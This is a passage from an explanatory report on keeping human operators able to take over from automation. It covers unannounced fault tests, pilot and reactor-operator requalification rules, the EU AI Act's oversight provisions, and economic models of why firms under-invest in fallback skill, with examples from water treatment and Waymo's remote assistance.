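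A rehearsed check can overstate how well operators would handle an unexpected fault, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose operators notice 70 per cent of faults in time, correctly diagnose 80 per cent of the ones they notice, and act correctly on 95 per cent of the ones they diagnose. They then handle 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 53 per cent, of faults successfully. If the assessor announces that there is a fault, the same operators, with the same skill, succeed 76 per cent of the time because they don't have to notice it. If they also know which fault it will be, they don't have to diagnose it either, and the rate rises to 95 per cent.

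The assessor should therefore score noticing, diagnosing and acting separately. For the faulty chlorine sensor, the scores might be based on the following records.

| Skill | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the first detectable sign to the operator's first check, and any false alarms |
| Diagnosing | The part the operator thinks is faulty, and the checks that led to that conclusion |
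| Acting | Time taken to restore the dose, how far it swings, and any unsafe actions |

An operator who misses the fault never gets to diagnose it. After recording the miss, the assessor can point out the unusual reading and let the exercise continue, so the employer learns whether the operator also needs practice at the other two skills. An operator who notices a fault too late may need a better alarm, while one who notices it but blames the wrong part needs practice with a wider range of faults.

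Some test sessions should contain no fault. If every session has one, operators will search for it from the first minute, which they do not do on an ordinary night. A session without a fault also shows whether they raise false alarms. When a fault occurs, it should sometimes come after a long uneventful period and develop gradually. The FAA lists subtle degradation of an aircraft's control and guidance systems among the events that challenge pilots flying by hand.

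At least one fault should be new to the operator. The assessor can change which pump fails to test whether the operator can apply a known procedure to different equipment. A harder test would combine an accurate sensor with a contaminated hand sample, so that the usual rule of trusting the sample leads to the wrong answer. Operators will talk to each other afterwards, so the assessor needs enough faults to avoid repeating them.

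Employers should tell staff that unannounced tests take place, but not when. They should run the tests on a simulator or on equipment that is safely out of service. Bainbridge advised against making a live computer fail more often because, although this would keep operators alert, they would stop trusting the computer.

As with trainees, a few exercises are not enough to judge one person's competence. An operator who can handle 95 per cent of faults still has about a 14 per cent chance of failing at least one of three exercises, so a failure justifies more practice and another test but is a poor reason for dismissal. Pooling results gives a better measure of the group's skill. If 20 operators each attempt three exercises and succeed in 48 of the 60, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 68 to 88 per cent, and it would be wider if some operators were much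 better than others. A sample of this size is enough to detect a collapse in skill but could easily miss a small decline.

### Manual flying in US airlines

US rules require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres under manual control. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from a bounced landing or an upset (an unintended extreme attitude or speed). Pilots must also practise with an instructor how to recover from a full stall. They do all this in a high-grade simulator, and must have completed the recurrent training within the 24 calendar months before they fly for the airline.

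The rule does not specify how much pilots should fly by hand between those sessions. The FAA's guidance encourages manual flying on ordinary flights and regular assessment of it, but has no legal force. The agency advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also discourages blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, because it wants captains to judge each situation.

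This advice is reasonable when nobody knows the right quota, but it makes a lack of practice hard to detect. An airline can meet the binding rule while its pilots fly very little by hand. A fixed interval does not guarantee a standard of performance either. On the invented curve for the water-treatment works, the success rate would fall to 38 per cent after 24 months. This illustrates why an airline needs test results as well as a schedule, although the figure is not an estimate for pilots, who at least take off and land in between.

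Airlines can also use the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), which replaces set training hours with proficiency-based training and tests that the airline derives from a detailed analysis of the job. They can then spend more time on the skills that fade fastest, provided that the analysis includes automation failures and the tests are not just rehearsed exercises.

### Requalifying US reactor operators

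The rules for nuclear reactor operators are much more specific. eCFR's *Subpart F*, as of 6 August 2026, requires each operator to complete a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months and is promptly followed by another. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they show they can carry out a broad sample of the necessary actions.

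The rule also lists 27 kinds of manipulation and fault for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant. Operators cover 12 of them every year, including reactor startup and shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They cover the others every two years, including a nuclear instrument failure and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which governs the rate of the nuclear reaction. Operators may use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant. An accelerated programme must be available to operators whose evaluations clearly show they need it.

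To keep an active licence, a power reactor operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job.

Even these rules leave important gaps. An operator can meet the minimum number of shifts without ever having to take over, because the rule counts time in the role regardless of what happens during it. Senior operators get credit for manipulations they direct others to perform, so they may do few themselves. The requalification rule sets no pass mark for the operating test and does not require assessors to use unannounced or unfamiliar faults. Plants may also depart from the prescribed lectures, practice and evaluation if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a programme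 based on a "systems approach to training", so the list of 27 is not a universal minimum.

Employers mostly run the tests themselves. A notice by the NRC (1994) describes a proposal to stop requiring every operator to pass an examination run by the regulator during the six-year licence. The current rule lets the regulator either accept the employer's certification that an operator has passed or run the examination itself. An employer knows its plant well, but it also has a reason to avoid failing operators it needs to staff its shifts.

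The rules may have changed since August. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a US group that promotes nuclear energy, gave 23 November 2026 as the publication date for a final rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight. The rule is part of a wider overhaul that the NRC described as its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. Before planning their next programme, reactor owners should check whether any of the new rules change the requalification requirements.

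### AI literacy and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act originally required every organisation that provides or uses AI systems at work to ensure that its staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill to make informed decisions about using AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account people's experience and the setting in which they use the system, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

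EU lawmakers said they replaced the strict duty because stakeholders had reported that it did not suit every organisation, and data suggested that it added to the burden on smaller companies in particular. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. An employer could probably meet the new duty with a suitable course, even if nobody checked whether staff could spot the system's errors.

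Stronger duties cover high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, override their output and stop them safely. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

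Neither article applies yet in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

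The articles do not define the necessary competence, set a test or say how often people should refresh their skills. Article 26 expressly leaves employers free to organise oversight as they choose. Overseers may also be aware of automation bias without being able to resist it. A person might explain the term in a quiz and still accept a wrong recommendation during a busy shift.

Under the Digital Omnibus, both articles no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including those on human oversight, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. A factory could therefore have a machine designed for human oversight but no duty under the AI Act to have a competent person oversee it.

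The AI system that recommends chlorine targets would probably count as high-risk if the water-treatment works were in the EU, because the Act covers safety components in water supply and a bad recommendation could endanger health. The works could define "necessary competence" in its own written standard. For example, an operator might have to reject at least eight of ten planted bad recommendations and at most one of ten good ones, then set the target correctly in nine of ten new cases with the system off. The works could repeat the test every four months at first, and lengthen the interval only if operators still met the standard on their first attempt.

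## Who pays for skill that is rarely used

An employer that sets its own standard of competence has a reason to set it low. Practice costs money every month, but the employer benefits only when the automation fails, which may be years away. By then the trained operator may work for someone else. An organisation can therefore let a skill fade even when keeping it would be worth the money.

### Savings now, losses later

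Suppose practice costs a plant £50,000 a year and removes a 5 per cent annual chance of a £2 million accident. It then prevents an average of £100,000 in losses a year, twice what it costs. But a manager who cancels it and leaves after three years saves £150,000, has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing no accident, and passes less skilled operators on to the next manager.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the saving that managers see from AI is more than ten times the measurable later cost whenever the organisation has no apprenticeships. The paper builds on work by Caosun and Aral, who describe an "augmentation trap" in which AI leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes because whoever decides how much to use it has a shorter time horizon than the workers do. Output rises at first whether or not the trap follows, so output figures can't be used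 to predict it.

UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes an accounting firm whose accountants had relied for years on software to track the depreciation of assets. The firm noticed that they had lost the skill only when a client found errors in reports the team had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software's supplier to fix the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work.

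### Becker on general training

Even a patient employer may hesitate to train people who can leave. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, analysed this problem for general training, which is useful to many employers. A hospital that trains a doctor, for example, also makes that doctor more valuable to other hospitals. In a competitive labour market, it then has to raise the doctor's pay by as much as the training raised the value of the doctor's work, or lose the doctor to a rival. Either way, the hospital gets no return on the training, so it will provide it only if someone else pays for it.

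Becker concluded that trainees pay for their training by accepting lower wages while they learn. If a trainee could produce £30,000 of work in a year, and training cost £8,000 in instruction and lost output, the wage would be £22,000.

Who pays for rarely used skill depends on competition between employers. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) surveys theories in which labour markets are imperfect and firms pay for general training. A firm has more reason to pay for knowledge useful only at its own plant, such as which valve isolates which pump.

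Becker's solution looks weak for skills that operators rarely use. Trainees will accept lower pay now only if they expect higher pay later, and another employer may not be able to tell who could handle a failure that nobody has seen for ten years.

### How the human-fallback model works

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published a model of how much a firm should involve a worker in a task that AI usually does better. They call this involvement "engagement", and it could mean reviewing the AI's work closely or doing some cases by hand. The model covers two periods, treated here as years.

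| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of tasks the worker completes correctly alone | 0.25 |
| *α* | Share the AI completes correctly when it works | 0.5 this year, 0.6 next year |
| *π* | Chance that the AI cannot be used | 0.45 this year, 0.35 next year |
| *h* | Engagement, from 0 to 1 | The firm chooses |
| *δ* | How strongly engagement pulls output towards the worker's own level | 0.05 |
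| *γ* | Speed at which skill erodes | 0.3 |
| *φ* | Speed of learning | 0.5 |

When the AI works, the share of tasks completed correctly is

*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*).

If the worker is less accurate than the AI, *s* − *α* is negative and engagement reduces output. When the AI fails, the worker does all the work and the share is *s*.

Skill then changes in two ways. It erodes when the AI works and the worker is not involved, and it grows when the worker is engaged. The worker's skill next year is

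*s* + (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*).

Skill stays level when engagement *h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*), which is 57 per cent in the example. If the AI failed only 1 per cent of the time, the required engagement would be 98 per cent. The equation expresses Bainbridge's point about reliable machines.

The example uses figures from the paper, which are illustrative and not estimates from a real firm. Suppose also that each worker has 1,000 tasks a year and each correct one earns £365. The best level of engagement for this worker is 61 per cent:

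1. This year, the firm completes about four fewer tasks and loses £1,537.
2. Next year, the worker's skill is 0.253. Without engagement it would have fallen to 0.209.
3. The more skilled worker completes about 15 more tasks when the AI fails, which earns £5,650.
4. The market wage for that extra skill is £3,958, leaving the firm with £1,692, or £1,608 after discounting by 5 per cent for the delay.

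The firm gains only about £70, because the worker receives 70 per cent of the extra revenue as pay. With so small a gain, a slight change in the AI's expected failure rate would change the decision. If the firm expected the AI to fail 34 per cent of the time next year instead of 35, it would not engage the worker at all, while at 36 per cent it would engage the worker fully.

A firm whose workers cannot leave engages the least skilled most:

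| Skill this year | Best engagement | Skill next year | Skill next year without engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.35 | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The firm wants an adequate fallback at the lowest cost. Less skilled workers gain more skill from each hour of engagement, and their extra skill adds less to the wage bill. The firm lets the best worker in the table lose skill because that worker will still be above the firm's target of 0.253.

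If the firm expects the AI to fail less often next year, the firm reduces engagement because it will need the worker less. If it expects the AI to do better work but fail just as often, engagement does not change, because the worker's skill matters next year only when the AI is off.

### When workers can leave

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the market wage for each level of skill, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill and lead to higher pay later. This competition gives them a reason to engage workers even in the final year, when a single firm would stop.

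Competition can reverse who gets the practice. Engaging workers just below the AI's standard reduces output very little. Extra skill also raises their future pay more, under the model's assumption that wages rise faster at higher skill levels. Firms may therefore engage their strongest workers most and neglect the weakest, although the weakest would benefit most from practice if the AI failed.

A better AI now increases engagement, because workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one of the paper's examples, engagement was highest when the AI failed half the time, and workers stopped engaging altogether when it failed less than about 13 per cent of the time. This pattern depends on the assumption that people learn most from a system that sometimes works and sometimes fails. The pattern held under several changes to the learning formula but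 disappeared when people could learn from failures alone or from a working AI alone.

The possibility that workers will leave can also reduce engagement, as Becker's argument suggests. Singh and colleagues prove that this happens when workers care little about which job builds more skill. Even identical firms can then behave differently. In one example, one firm engaged its workers fully, while the other did nothing, later hired from the same pool and earned about 3.6 per cent more per worker. Letting firms offer cash bonuses did not remove this free-riding.

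*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole professions. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the saving, while the future shortage of experts affects everyone who hires from that profession. Lovett expects the problem where AI takes over the tasks beginners learn from and schools cannot easily replace those tasks. He presents this as a prediction, not an observed result.

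### A supervisor who may never find out

All these calculations assume that the firm knows how good the worker and the AI are. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically why a supervisor may never learn which is better.

Their example is a doctor who uses a machine's advice to decide whether to do a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the advice was right only by doing the biopsy. If the machine correctly classifies a patient as healthy and the doctor agrees, the doctor does no biopsy, so the correct advice doesn't count in the machine's favor.

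Suppose the doctor thinks the machine is one of two types. The better type detects 90 per cent of illnesses and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy patients. The worse type detects 70 per cent and raises false alarms for 20 per cent. The doctor's own ability lies between the two.

The machine is in fact the better type, and 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor who follows its advice sees 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3, but each false alarm halves those odds. The doctor's trust therefore collapses, even though the machine also gave 810 correct all-clears that nobody checked.

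The doctor then starts to overrule the machine and biopsies some patients it had classified as healthy. Many of them turn out to be healthy, so the doctor's trust in the machine recovers and the cycle starts again. With these numbers, the formula in de Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs implies that the doctor's opinion never settles if fewer than about 23 per cent of patients are ill. If the machine were the worse type and more than about 44 per cent were ill, the doctor might permanently believe that it was the better type.

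In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". An employer could do this by checking a random sample of cases, including those where nobody acted. The water-treatment works, for example, could test water samples on randomly chosen nights as well as when the screen looks suspicious. Doctors, who cannot biopsy patients at random, can follow up some of those they sent home.

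The model leaves out one source of information, the total number of alarms. A doctor who counted them would see 180 per 1,000 patients, whereas the worse type of machine would raise 250. With good records, the doctor could therefore tell which type the machine is, even without extra checks.

### What the models leave out

In the human-fallback model, everyone knows when the AI has failed. Engaged workers who are less accurate than the AI only reduce its output while it is running, and never catch a hidden error. Catching such errors is much of the reason for having a person monitor a machine, so the model may undervalue engagement. Workers in the model who match or exceed the AI also keep their skill without practice, which contradicts the evidence on skill fade.

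The model counts a failed takeover only as lost revenue, but the harm can be far greater. If the AI in the example failed 1 per cent of the time in both years, a successful takeover would have to be worth about 40 times as much as an ordinary task before the firm engaged the worker at all. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 times as much to society, but the firm would bear only a quarter of the harm from a failed one. The takeover is then worth only 25 times as much to the firm, which is below the threshold of 40, so the firm lets the worker's skill decline.

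Liability could correct this. If the firm had to pay for half of the harm, the takeover would be worth 50 times as much to the firm, which would then keep the worker in practice. But liability works poorly when the firm cannot afford the damages, or when victims cannot prove that lost skill caused the accident.

The model also treats each worker separately, but many machines can fail at once. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during a power cut in San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

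Some of the consequences fell on others. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The remote workers may have been competent, but they had too much to do at once.

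### Mandating or sharing the practice

**Mandated practice** stops firms from gaining an advantage by neglecting skill, because every firm has to pay for the training. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) made stall and upset recovery training mandatory for US airline pilots. The rule stemmed mainly from the 2009 Colgan Air crash. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* reports agency estimates of up to $354 million in costs and $689 million in benefits. Those were forecasts, so they do not show that the training prevented accidents.

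Accreditation can have a similar effect. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* describes a standard that requires obstetric units to hold emergency drills at least once a year from 2021. The standard comes from the Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals. Like the airline rules, it ensures that staff practice but not that they perform well.

Pooled training centres let companies share the fixed cost of a simulator. If a simulator costs £400,000 a year to run and can train 200 operators, a company with 20 operators would pay £20,000 per operator to run it alone, but £2,000 per operator if ten such companies shared it. The companies could fund the centre through a compulsory levy based on the number of operators each employs, so that none could save money by hiring people its rivals had trained.

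The evidence for sharing training centres is indirect. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* lists scarce resources, teachers and training places among the main barriers to surgical education in poorer countries. Sharing could ease all three shortages, but this does not show that shared centres produce better operators. Operators would also learn little about the layout of their own plant from a common simulator, so each employer would still have to provide some practice itself.

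**Shared specialist teams** let a few people handle enough real failures to stay in practice. Each of the 2,000 operators in the earlier example met a failure about once every nine years. If 20 specialists handled all 220 failures a year, each would average 11. Their employer could concentrate its training budget on those 20, although someone on site would still have to notice the failure and keep things safe until a specialist took over.

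Waymo's remote team can support a large fleet in normal conditions, but requests surged during the power cut. If a team gets 60 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, two people can just keep up. If a blackout raises the number to 3,000, the team needs 100 people. The employer has to plan for the surge or design the machines to reach a safe state without help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argues that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote help.

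The choice between these remedies depends partly on how failures occur. A shared team suits failures that happen one at a time and leave an hour to respond, such as a drifting chlorine sensor. If a storm could disable the sensors at every works in the region on the same night, each works needs its own competent operator, and mandated practice or a shared training centre would be better uses of the money.
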